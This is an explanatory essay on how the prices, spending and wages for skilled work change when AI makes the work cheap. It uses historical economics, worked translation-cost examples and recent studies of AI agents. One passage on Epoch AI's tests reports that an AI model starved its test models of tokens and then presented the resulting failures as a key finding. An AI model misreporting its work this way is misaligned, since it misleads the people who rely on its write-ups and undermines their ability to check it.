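# What happens to the price and pay of skilled work when a machine makes it cheap

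## The different things meant by the value of a task

When a machine can do a skilled task at very low cost, the price of the work, the total amount buyers spend on it, the hours people put into it and their pay for those hours all change together. Economists study prices and spending under price theory, which explains what goods sell for, and hours and pay under labour economics, which explains whom employers hire and at what wage. Economists were writing about stocking machinery two centuries ago, and much of their reasoning also applies to software that drafts translations or computer code. There is no general rule about whether workers end up richer or poorer when their work becomes cheap.

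Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "value". In *The theory of political economy*, the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons complained that debates in economics ended in quarrels over words because nobody had settled whether value was a numerical ratio, a mental state or a mass of goods.

The value of a task has five meanings that matter here. Usefulness is what the result does for the person who has it, and economists measure it by the most that person would pay rather than go without. The price per unit is what a buyer pays for one translation or one photograph. Total spending is that price multiplied by the number bought. Hourly pay is what a worker earns for an hour of work, and the skill premium is the extra pay or demand that a more skilled worker gets over a less skilled one. Someone who says AI has made translation worthless could mean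 any of the five, and could easily be right about the price but wrong about the usefulness.

### Cheap water and dear diamonds

Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry Into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), separated "value in use" from "value in exchange", meaning the power to buy other goods. He observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal. Smith did not solve this puzzle in that passage. The solution economists now accept came about a century later, from Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras.

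They distinguished the usefulness of all the water a person has from the usefulness of one more litre, which economists call its marginal utility. A household needs the first few litres a day to survive, but uses the last few on the lawn. Losing any one litre would only mean watering the lawn a little less, so the household will pay no more for a litre than that watering is worth to it, however vital water is as a whole. Diamonds were rare enough that even the last one sold went to someone who badly wanted it.

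Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), made the same point with salt and tea. People spent much more on tea, but shipwrecked men with a few pounds of each to last a year would value the salt more. On land, salt was so cheap that everyone already had nearly all they could use, and another pound was worth little to them.

Marshall also named the buyer's benefit from a low price consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would pay for something minus what the buyer does pay. In his example, a man would buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings, a second if the price fell to 14, and so on down to a seventh at 2 shillings. The table shows Marshall's schedule at every price.

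| Price per pound (shillings) | Pounds bought | Worth to him, at least | He spends | Consumer surplus, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 34 | 28 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 44 | 30 | 14 |
| 6 | 4 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 4 | 5 | 54 | 20 | 34 |
| 3 | 6 | 57 | 18 | 39 |
| 2 | 7 | 59 | 14 | 45 |

In each row the price falls and the usefulness of the tea rises, but spending climbs from 20 shillings to 30 and then drops to 14. Judged by spending, seven pounds of tea would matter less to this man than one. Whether spending rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand.

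The price of a photo fell all the way down such a schedule. Brynjolfsson (2025) puts the number of photos taken worldwide at 80 billion in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of each fell from 50 cents to zero. On those figures, about $40 billion a year of spending on individual photos disappeared as people took twenty times as many. Brynjolfsson groups film photography with printed encyclopedias, as goods whose replacement lowers gross domestic product (GDP, the usual measure of a country's output) and raises consumer surplus. Part of that gain is a transfer, because buyers now keep the money they used to pay producers for the original quantity of photos, and only the benefit from the additional photos is new.

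Generative AI shows a similar gap between usefulness and spending. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in March 2026 and offered each user one random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who accepted at each sum, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50. Subscribers who give up access also stop paying for it, so this figure already excludes the price and directly measures consumer surplus. For 115 million users, it comes to about $172 billion a year. The companies' worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025.

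The ratio's direction is more reliable than its exact size. The survey question was hypothetical, and the median user would have accepted about $11.40, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. Marshall had warned that nobody can guess accurately what people would pay at prices far from the ones they know. Here 12% of users refused even $500, and the economists counted no valuation above that sum, which probably makes their total too low. In *What is generative AI worth?*, on the same project's website, Nguyen later estimated the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, and the average valuation had fallen slightly.

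### Scarce goods and goods that labour can multiply

Marginal utility explains why buyers will not pay much for one more unit of something plentiful, but not why some things become plentiful and others stay rare. David Ricardo had already distinguished these two kinds of goods in *On The Principles of Political Economy, and Taxation* (1817). He argued that anything with a price must be useful, but that usefulness does not measure the price. The price of some goods depends on "scarcity alone", because no amount of labour can add to their supply. His examples are rare statues and pictures, scarce books and coins, and wines from grapes that grow only on a particular soil. Their prices vary with the wealth and tastes of the people who want them.

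According to Ricardo, people can multiply most goods almost without limit if they are willing to put in the labour. He meant his laws of price to cover only these goods, and only where competition works "without restraint". A modern economist would call such a good a reproducible output, because sellers can supply any quantity of it at about the same cost per unit, whereas the statue is a scarce output.

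A good can move from one group to the other, as diamonds, Smith's own example, have done. Factories, most of them in China and India, now grow diamonds that are chemically and physically identical to mined ones. Their output of jewellery-quality stones rose from about 6 million carats in 2020 to more than 60 million in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges* (2026). The article gives the average American shop price of a one-carat stone as $792 lab-grown and $4,661 natural. The jewellery trade magazine JCK (2026) reports that analyst Edahn Golan's wholesale price index for lab-grown diamonds has fallen 96% since 2018. Randall (2026), in *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms*, reports that natural diamond prices have also fallen, by more than half from their post-pandemic peak, with mid-range stones the most exposed.

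Spending on lab-grown diamonds rose as their wholesale price fell. In the second quarter of 2026, wholesale prices were 13% lower than a year before, while American specialty jewellers' sales of lab-grown pieces rose 24%, as JCK reports from Golan's data. Shoppers spent about as much per piece as before and bought more pieces. The shop price need not fall as far as the wholesale price. Retailers were still adding a markup of more than 80%, according to JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Are in Freefall; Retail Margins May Be Next* (2026).

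### Why competition pulls price towards cost

Ricardo explains how a reproducible good gets its price with the example of a yard of cloth that costs 20 shillings to make, including ordinary profit. When foreign buyers want more cloth, the price rises to 25 shillings. Clothiers then earn more than people in other trades, so capital moves into cloth-making, and output grows until the price falls back to 20 shillings and the extra profit is gone. Ricardo insists that this holds even if demand has doubled or quadrupled. Higher demand therefore increases the amount of cloth made, but the price still settles at the cost of production.

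Ricardo measured cost mainly in labour. Economists today use marginal cost, the cost of the labour, materials, electricity and anything else needed to produce one more unit. If a seller charges well above marginal cost, a rival can charge slightly less and still profit on each sale. A seller who charges below it loses money on every additional unit. These pressures keep the price near marginal cost, provided there are many sellers, new ones can enter, and buyers see the rival versions as interchangeable.

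Those conditions often don't hold. In mid-2026 some Chinese growers of rough diamonds raised their prices by at least 30% although their production costs were very low, and Golan called such increases opportunistic moves in a consolidating market. The theory also fits software poorly, because one more copy costs almost nothing to make and a company that sold at that price would never recover its development costs.

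For Ricardo, a good's value depends on the labour needed to make it now, even if it was made earlier with more. He imagines workers who, with new machinery, make 2,000 pairs of stockings in the time they used to take to make 1,000. Each new pair exchanges for half as much as before. So does every old pair still in the warehouse, though it took twice the labour, because buyers won't pay extra for an identical pair that was harder to make.

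### From the price of an output to the pay of a worker

The stocking example also shows that a lower price need not mean lower pay. The same people make twice as many pairs at half the price, so they bring in as much money as before, and their hourly pay could stay the same. This assumes that buyers want all 2,000 pairs. If they wanted only 1,200, two fifths of the stocking-makers' time would have no use in that trade, whatever the hourly rate. Ricardo allowed for something like this in his other version of the story, where the workers keep making 1,000 pairs and use the time saved to make 500 hats.

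Ricardo had less to say about differences in skill. He recognised that a working jeweller's day was worth more than a common labourer's, but he thought the scale of relative pay hardly changed once formed, so he set the matter aside. That assumption is reasonable for comparing cloth with linen over ten years, but poor for a machine that does the jeweller's work but not the labourer's, or one that lets the labourer do the jeweller's work. Suppose a jeweller earns $60 an hour and a labourer $20, and a new tool raises the labourer's pay to $30. Average pay across the two rises from $40 to $45, while the skill premium, measured as the ratio of the jeweller's pay to the labourer's, falls from three to two.

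A task is one piece of work within a job, such as translating a page or reconciling an account. An output is what the buyer receives from one or more tasks, such as a finished translation. A job is all the tasks that one person does for a living. A translator drafts, looks up terms, asks the client what an ambiguous sentence means, proofreads and sends invoices, and the client buys none of these separately. Software that drafts a page in seconds automates only one of these tasks. How much cheaper the output becomes depends on how much of the translator's time went into drafting, and the future of the job depends on the translator's other tasks.

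### An invented example

The calculations that follow all use the same invented numbers. A translator takes two hours to translate a 1,000-word business document. The translator works alone, has no other expenses and earns $40 an hour, so the translation sells for $80.

| Measure | Before the machine |
|---|---|
| Price per document | $80 |
| Documents bought per month | 1,000 |
| Total spending per month | $80,000 |
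| Hours of work per document | 2 |
| Hours of work per month | 2,000 |
| Hourly pay | $40 |

The 2,000 hours would keep about twelve people in full-time work. They are all equally good at it, so there is no skill premium to measure yet. The usefulness of the translations is at least $80,000 a month, since nobody would pay $80 for a document worth less to them. It is probably much more. A buyer who would have paid up to $200 gets a consumer surplus of $120.

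Then a machine produces a draft of the same document for $0.50, and a person needs half an hour to check it. These two figures do not settle the new price, the number of documents sold or the checker's pay. For that, someone judging the task has to answer seven questions, in this order:

1. What does the automated version cost once set-up, human checking and the expected cost of errors are added to the machine's running cost?
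2. Do buyers accept it as the same thing as the version that a person makes?
3. How much of the saving reaches buyers as a lower price, a share that economists call pass-through?
4. How much more do they buy at that price?
5. Which tasks are left for people, and how much expertise do those tasks require?
6. What does the remaining work pay?
7. How fast does the change come, and who bears the losses in the meantime?

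## Counting the full cost of the automated version

The $0.50 in the translation example pays for a draft that nobody has read. Someone may have to check it before the company sends it to a customer, and someone will bear the loss if a mistake gets through. Someone also had to choose the software and load the company's terminology into it. A fair comparison with the $80 human translation includes all of these costs per accepted output, meaning per document that the buyer keeps and uses, because rejected drafts cost money too.

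For one accepted output, the full cost is

*C* = *m* + *S*/*N* + *h* × *w* + *q* × *D*

Here *m* is the machine's running cost, *S* is the setup cost, and *N* is the number of outputs over which the buyer spreads the setup cost. A person paid *w* an hour spends *h* hours checking. The chance that an error escapes notice is *q*, and *D* is the average damage from such an error.

In the simplest version of the example, set-up costs nothing and errors do no harm. An unchecked translation therefore costs only the $0.50 running cost. Half an hour of checking at $40 an hour adds $20, bringing the total to $20.50.

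Real buyers can rarely ignore the other two costs. Suppose set-up takes $6,000 of staff time and lasts a year. An agency that handles 1,000 documents a month pays $0.50 per document for set-up. A small exporter with ten documents a month pays $50 per document, and saves less than $10 on each one compared with hiring the translator. Suppose instead that set-up is free but a serious mistake costs the client $500 on average, and that one in 20 unchecked drafts contains such a mistake, compared with one in 200 checked drafts.

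| Version of the translation | Running cost | Set-up | Checking | Expected damage | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, errors harmless | $0.50 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Checked, errors harmless | $0.50 | $0 | $20 | $0 | $20.50 |
| Checked, errors harmless, small exporter | $0.50 | $50 | $20 | $0 | $70.50 |
| Unchecked, errors costly | $0.50 | $0 | $0 | $25 | $25.50 |
| Checked, errors costly | $0.50 | $0 | $20 | $2.50 | $23.00 |

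When errors are costly, the version that looked forty times cheaper becomes the more expensive of the two. Checking costs $20 per document and prevents a mistake in 4.5% of them, so it saves money when a mistake would do more than about $444 of damage. It would therefore make sense for a company to check its contracts but not its canteen menus.

### The most that work by hand can earn

If buyers see human and automated translations as interchangeable, nobody will pay a person more for a translation than the full cost of the automated version. Dividing that cost by the hours a person needs gives a ceiling on the person's hourly pay. Checked machine work costs $20.50 and a person needs two hours, so the ceiling is $10.25 an hour. Against unchecked work, it is $0.25 an hour. The pay of the translator who earned $40 is now limited by the cost of the automated version, just as the price of Ricardo's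 old stockings depends on what a new pair costs to make.

Human translators make mistakes too. If a translator leaves as many errors as the checked machine does, the expected damage is the same and the ceiling on the translator's price stays at $10.25. A translator who leaves fewer errors can charge more, up to the difference in expected damage.

The $10.25 ceiling also assumes that the checker still earns $40 an hour. Translators and checkers may well be the same people, and if their pay falls, checking gets cheaper and the ceiling drops. At a common hourly wage *w*, a translation by hand costs 2*w* and a checked machine translation costs $0.50 plus 0.5*w*. Translating by hand is cheaper only when *w* is below about $0.33. In practice, translators cannot regain this work by accepting lower pay, because a checked machine translation takes a quarter of the labour.

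The ceiling applies to the pay for translating by hand. It doesn't predict what any translator will earn, because a translator who can get $30 an hour elsewhere will stop translating by hand. It also doesn't limit the pay of the person who checks the machine's translation.

### Token prices and the price of a finished job

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the business document comes to 2,000 tokens in each language, reading it costs about 1.6 cents and writing the translation costs 8 cents. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, the total rises to roughly the $0.50 in the example, about five times as much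 at the same price per token.

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling very fast. The research group Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the decline is four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the example of a 75% score on a doctoral-level multiple-choice science exam, which cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and about $0.0004 in mid-2026.

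TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that this is the cost of reaching a set level of performance, not the average price customers pay. It also shouldn't be read as the price of work, because an exam comes with an answer key and the cost per question therefore excludes checking. In the translation example, a thirteenfold fall cuts the running cost from $0.50 to $0.04. A buyer of unchecked work gets the whole benefit, but the full cost of a checked translation falls only from $20.50 to $20.04, a saving of about 2%.

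Heavy users are spending much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending was near zero in February and about $600 by late August. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in the research department generated 56 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

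Researchers now hand work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without supervision, and they run several at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the average running time as 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median spending by that average gives roughly $50 or a little more for each hour an agent runs, which is about what a skilled person might cost. But running time doesn't measure useful work, and an agent may do far more in an hour than a person does, or nothing useful. The staff seem to want the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best ones.

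Bills can rise while prices fall because buyers move to stronger models, give them longer tasks and let them work for longer on each. The running cost can therefore be a significant part of the total for demanding jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". A translation that a cheaper model handles well is probably one of them.

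### Paying for the attempts that fail

The formula gives the cost of an accepted output, but many attempts are rejected. OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed which tasks they handed over, so better choices may explain some of the improvement. Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI put it at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

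The cost of a failure depends on what happens next. Suppose a checker spends half an hour on every machine translation and a person redoes each rejected one from scratch for $80. The average cost is then $20.50 for the machine and the checker, plus $80 times the share rejected. That comes to $37.30 at OpenAI's highest success rate of 79%, $63.70 at 46%, and $80.50 at 25%, which is slightly more than having a person do everything. These success rates are for research work, not translation, but the same arithmetic applies. At these costs, a machine that succeeds less than about 26% of the time is not worth trying.

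The automated version costs less when bad drafts are quick to recognise. If the checker can reject a failed draft in three minutes, for $2, the average cost at a 25% success rate drops from $80.50 to $67. An unreliable tool can therefore save money on work whose failures are obvious.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it sets for its employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this score as 65% of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work, and a person would still have had to find and fix each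 mistake.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Catching the mistake required checking how the experiment was set up, so someone who read only the write-up would have been misled.

Omissions are even harder for a checker to catch. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by a company that sells training data, a woman asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent answered correctly that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so the checker has to know the rule already to notice that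 it is missing. If the gain were the full $250,000 and the tax rate 15%, missing the deadline would cost her $37,500. A 1% chance of that adds $375 to the full cost of the advice.

By November the best model had improved. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Astra and Fable roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores, so their 17-point gap on office work is a good reason not to treat the price of a benchmark score as the price of a given quality of work.

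The Remote Labor Index measures the share of 240 real freelance projects, across 23 fields, that an AI agent can complete to an acceptable standard. According to a commenter on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent in 2025 completed 2.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were work below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed files. In the translation example, a success rate of 2.5% would raise the average cost to $98.50, well above the human price. Those agents are several generations behind the models in Epoch's tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. More recently, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reports that agents also rarely met professional standards on a separate, new benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

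### The argument that checking will stay expensive

In all these examples, the machine's work is cheap or getting cheaper, while the human time it requires is not. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that matches people at most intellectual work.) They separate the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result, and argue that the gap between the two widens.

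Economists used to expect machines to take over routine work, which people can write down as rules. Catalini and colleagues argue instead that companies can automate any task whose success they can measure, however complex or prestigious it is. They argue that this keeps getting cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate. Competition then pulls the price of measurable work, and the pay of people who do it, towards the cost of the computing.

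Nothing comparable lowers the cost of verification. It takes human attention and experience, and sometimes the checker has to wait months to see whether a decision was right. So the range of work that machines can do grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. The economists call this difference the measurability gap. They expect high earnings to move to people who can certify machine work and to firms that accept liability when it goes wrong.

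The two costs divide work into four zones. The names in the table are theirs and the examples are invented.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: a simple sales chart | Runaway Risk Zone: a long contract in a language that nobody at the company reads |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: a repaired antique chair | Pure Tacit Zone: advice to two quarrelling business partners |

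Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, because a firm can profit from using unchecked work there even when the public loses. In the translation example with costly errors, skipping the check saves the seller $20 per document but adds $22.50 to the expected damage. A seller who must compensate the client in full will therefore check, but one who bears only half the damage won't, because skipping the check saves $20 and adds only $11.25 to the seller's expected costs. The buyer sees a cheaper translation and pays for the mistakes later. This is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the decision, and Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that return it to the seller.

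As support, they point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the theory, but we would also expect it if companies simply released whatever early models could do.

### How well its assumptions hold

The claim about measurement looks broadly right but too strong as a rule, because a metric seems to make automation more likely without guaranteeing it. Models fell short on Epoch AI's tasks even though a grader could measure success against written requirements. Hong and colleagues did find that models performed better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. The $50 agent-hour also suggests that a price can move towards the cost of computing without moving towards zero.

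The most important assumption is that checking stays expensive, and it could fail in several ways. The simplest is that the machine becomes reliable enough for people to check less. Suppose unchecked translations improve until only one in 200 contains a serious mistake, as good as the checked ones were. The company could then check one document in ten to make sure the quality holds. The average cost of checking would fall from $20 to $2 per document, and the full cost from $23 to about $5. Something similar has already happened on a small scale at Epoch AI, which removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step.

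Catalini and colleagues list three forces that could keep verification from falling behind. Better monitoring tools could condense an agent's actions so that an expert can review them quickly, which reduces *h* in the formula. New checkers could learn faster by practising on AI simulations. Developers could build systems that default to caution when nobody is supervising them, which limits *D*. Catalini and colleagues say all three require investment, but their theory does not show that anyone will invest enough.

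Checking can be cheap in some parts of mathematics and remain a burden in others. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a program can then check every step with almost no human time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Few business documents have anything like a formal proof, and no program can certify that a translated apology will sound sincere to the customer.

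The remaining option is to have one AI model check another. If that works, the cost of verification also tends towards the cost of computing, and verification is no longer the scarce resource in the theory. In Catalini and colleagues' summary, the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and the pay for human work tends towards the cost of the computing that could replicate it. Catalini and colleagues disagree because they think AI checkers give false confidence. Two models trained on similar material are likely to miss the same errors.

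How much this matters depends on how far the errors overlap. In the earlier example, the draft has a serious mistake in one document out of 20. If a second model checks it for $0.50 and catches nine mistakes in ten, the expected damage falls from $25 to $2.50, and the full cost is $3.50. If the second model tends to miss the same mistakes as the first and catches only one in ten, the full cost is $23.50, which is more than human checking costs. Some evidence supports the pessimistic case. Hong reports that in Epoch AI's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a different failure from missing a mistranslated clause, but a seller who relied on a checker that caught only one mistake in ten could believe that the translation costs $3.50 when it costs $23.50.

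## Telling scarce outputs from reproducible ones

The $10.25 ceiling on what a translator can earn by hand holds only if buyers treat a checked machine translation and a human one as interchangeable. They probably do for a canteen menu. But readers of a novel may care who translated it, and a court may refuse a document without an authorised translator's signature. Even if a machine could translate all three texts equally well, the ceiling might not hold for the novel or the court document, because the buyer may be paying for something besides the words.

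The old statues in Ricardo's example were scarce because nobody could make more of them. A machine-made copy can match the original in every way anyone can see or measure, and some buyers will still refuse it as a substitute. They may want a human maker, something other people cannot have, the attention of a particular person, or a name they trust. The law can also forbid the substitute.

### Human origin, and whether anyone can check it

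People may pay more for something because of its origin alone. A mined one-carat diamond still sells for about six times as much as an identical one from a factory. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews psychology studies that look for a similar premium on human work by showing people the same piece under different labels. Participants who believed that AI had made a painting liked it less and rated it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. In one study, participants gave lower ratings even though they said they could not tell the works apart. Studies of music and news headlines have found similar effects. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a maker with experiences of their own.

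People risk no money when they rate a story, though, so a lower rating may not mean they would pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to rate a short story labelled as human or AI work, then to state how much money and effort they would give to finish reading it, with real payments at stake. The AI label lowered the ratings but did not change how long people read or how much they would pay. Yet almost 40% of participants later said they would have paid less for the same story from an AI, according to Stuff (2025). A publisher relying on that survey would have expected a premium for human writing that was absent from the bids.

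Buyers on CGTrader, an online shop for three-dimensional computer models, seem to avoid AI work. Fortune (2026) reports that AI generated one in six uploaded models, but these made up only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 of revenue. The average AI model therefore sold for less than half the price of the others. Real purchases are better evidence than a survey, but these figures don't control for quality, so buyers may have avoided the AI models because they were worse. On a marketplace for images, by contrast, AI pictures raised total sales and displaced human creators, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam. Buyers there apparently accepted AI pictures as a substitute for human work.

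Even a strong preference for human work raises its price only if buyers can recognise it. The experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* used a set of 28 pictures. Half were minor works by famous artists, including Gauguin and Warhol, and the rest were AI imitations of their styles. Participants generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could, Columbia Business School reports. They still judged work to be more valuable when it was labelled as human-made. The bias against the AI label persisted even when AI had only helped a human artist, although people gave the artist more credit if they had first considered art made by AI alone. A translator who corrects machine drafts may therefore be unable to charge extra for the human work.

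Sellers of machine work have an incentive to pass it off as human. Purdue University describes the danger as adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot judge quality pay less for everything, and the better sellers leave. In the translation example, suppose clients would pay $100 for an advertisement they know a person translated and $20.50 for a checked machine version. If they cannot tell the two apart, they will pay something in between, depending on what share of the work they believe is human. Once the human share falls below about 75%, that price no longer covers the $80 that a human translation costs. Human translators then start to leave and the price falls further, even though clients value human work as much as before.

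Purdue proposes a remedy based on copyright and patents. If an office grants protection only to work with enough human involvement, and consumers can see its decision, the grant also serves as a certificate of origin. Sellers would gain as much from a false certificate as from a true one, so the office would need some way to check how much human involvement there was.

### Wanting what others cannot have

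A good can also be valuable because others can't get it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this on 118 people with a T-shirt that existed only for their laboratory's experiments. Participants wrote down the most they would pay, and anyone who bid more than a price then drawn at random bought the shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by misstating their valuation. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar up to three members of the group from bidding. The median bid among those who remained was $5, against $2.50 when everyone could bid. The average rose less, by about half.

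A later experiment with 446 people tested the explanation. Each participant bid for a print of a painting by one of the economists, knowing that coin flips might bar one, two or three other people from buying it. Raising the number who might be barred from one to three added 68 cents to an average bid of $3.67 when participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, but nothing when they knew that the others wanted it less. The pleasure seems to come from other people wanting the print and not getting it, rather than from rarity alone.

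In the last experiment, 100 people bid for the same print under two rules. One rule let everyone buy it, and the other barred a random 40% from buying. Exclusion raised the median bid from $4 to $6. Turning those customers away would have earned a seller more only if each print cost at least $2 to supply. When another copy costs almost nothing, as with a digital image, selling to everyone can still be more profitable.

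None of this shows that people prefer human work, because a seller can also limit copies of something a machine made. In a newer experiment by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints whose descriptions gave AI different degrees of involvement. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?*, an essay of April 2026, that being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-made art. Imas's explanation is that people see anything AI helped to make as always reproducible, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

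The two percentages measure what exclusivity adds within each kind of art, not the whole gap between human and AI work. Given the 21%, AI art can evidently carry some exclusivity, and a famous gallery or a strict limit on copies might add more.

### Attention, names and licences

Customers who want personal attention are buying someone's presence. Imas's main example is Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats with persuading customers to stay. Because the company changed the furniture along with the staffing, its experience is only weak evidence that attention alone draws customers. People also sometimes pay to avoid company. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026),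 points out that many passengers prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber.

A trusted name is valuable to a buyer who cannot judge the work. A company that reads no Japanese may pay an agency $50 for a translation it could get for $20.50, because the agency has a good record and will pay for mistakes. Such a reputation is scarce because it takes years to build. But it belongs to the agency, which can put its name on machine translations as soon as they are good enough. The reputation then earns money for the agency's owners, while the translators compete with the machine. A trusted name also does not guarantee a share of the market. Nobody else may sell Coca-Cola, yet Trammell reports that the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as rivals brought out other drinks.

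Legal limits can be the firmest of these barriers, but their effect depends on exactly which tasks the law reserves. Suppose all 1,000 documents in the example need an authorised translator's signature. If the law requires that person to do the translating, each document still takes two hours and the machine changes nothing. If it requires the person only to check and sign, each document takes half an hour. The twelve translators' 2,000 monthly hours could then cover 4,000 documents, and with only 1,000 to sign, competition among them would push the price down towards $20.50.

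A limit on the number of licences, by contrast, can keep the price far above $20.50, because no newcomer can undercut the licence holders. Three authorised people have about 500 hours a month between them, just enough to sign 1,000 documents. The licence is now what is scarce, and it doesn't protect the pay of the nine translators without one. Patents and copyrights create the same kind of scarcity, usually for companies. Legislators can remove any of these limits.

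### Imas's case that spending will move towards people

Imas uses these tastes to make a forecast for rich economies. When AI makes standardised goods cheap, households can buy everything they bought before and have money left over, which economists call a rise in real income. People soon have enough food and furniture but can always want a better teacher or a more attentive doctor, so a larger share of their spending goes to what Imas calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a service is part of its value. The sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, live performance and craft. Work moves there too, because a machine cannot supply the human part.

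Suppose a household spends $80 of every $100 on manufactured goods and $20 on music lessons and care. The price of the goods then halves, so the same purchases cost $60, leaving $40 to spend. If the household puts $10 of that into more goods and $30 into more lessons and care, it now spends $50 on each. The share spent on lessons and care has risen from 20% to 50%, even though the household buys more goods than before.

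Something like this happened to farming. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2% are now, although Americans eat at least as much. Imas relies on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, for an explanation. They separate two reasons why spending moves between sectors as a country grows. The price effect comes from one sector getting cheaper relative to another, and the income effect comes from people getting richer. In their model, for services and manufacturing,

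log(*spending on services* / *spending on manufactures*) = constant + (1 − *σ*) × log(*p*ₛ / *p*ₘ) + (1 − *σ*) × (*ε*ₛ − *ε*ₘ) × log(*C*)

The *p* terms are the two sectors' prices, and *C* is real consumption, or spending adjusted for prices. A low *σ* means buyers do not readily switch between sectors when relative prices change. Each *ε* measures how strongly demand for a sector's output grows with income. The middle term is the price effect, and the last term is the income effect. In data on American households, demand for services grew fastest with income and demand for farm products slowest. These differences persisted among richer households, although many older models had assumed they would fade.

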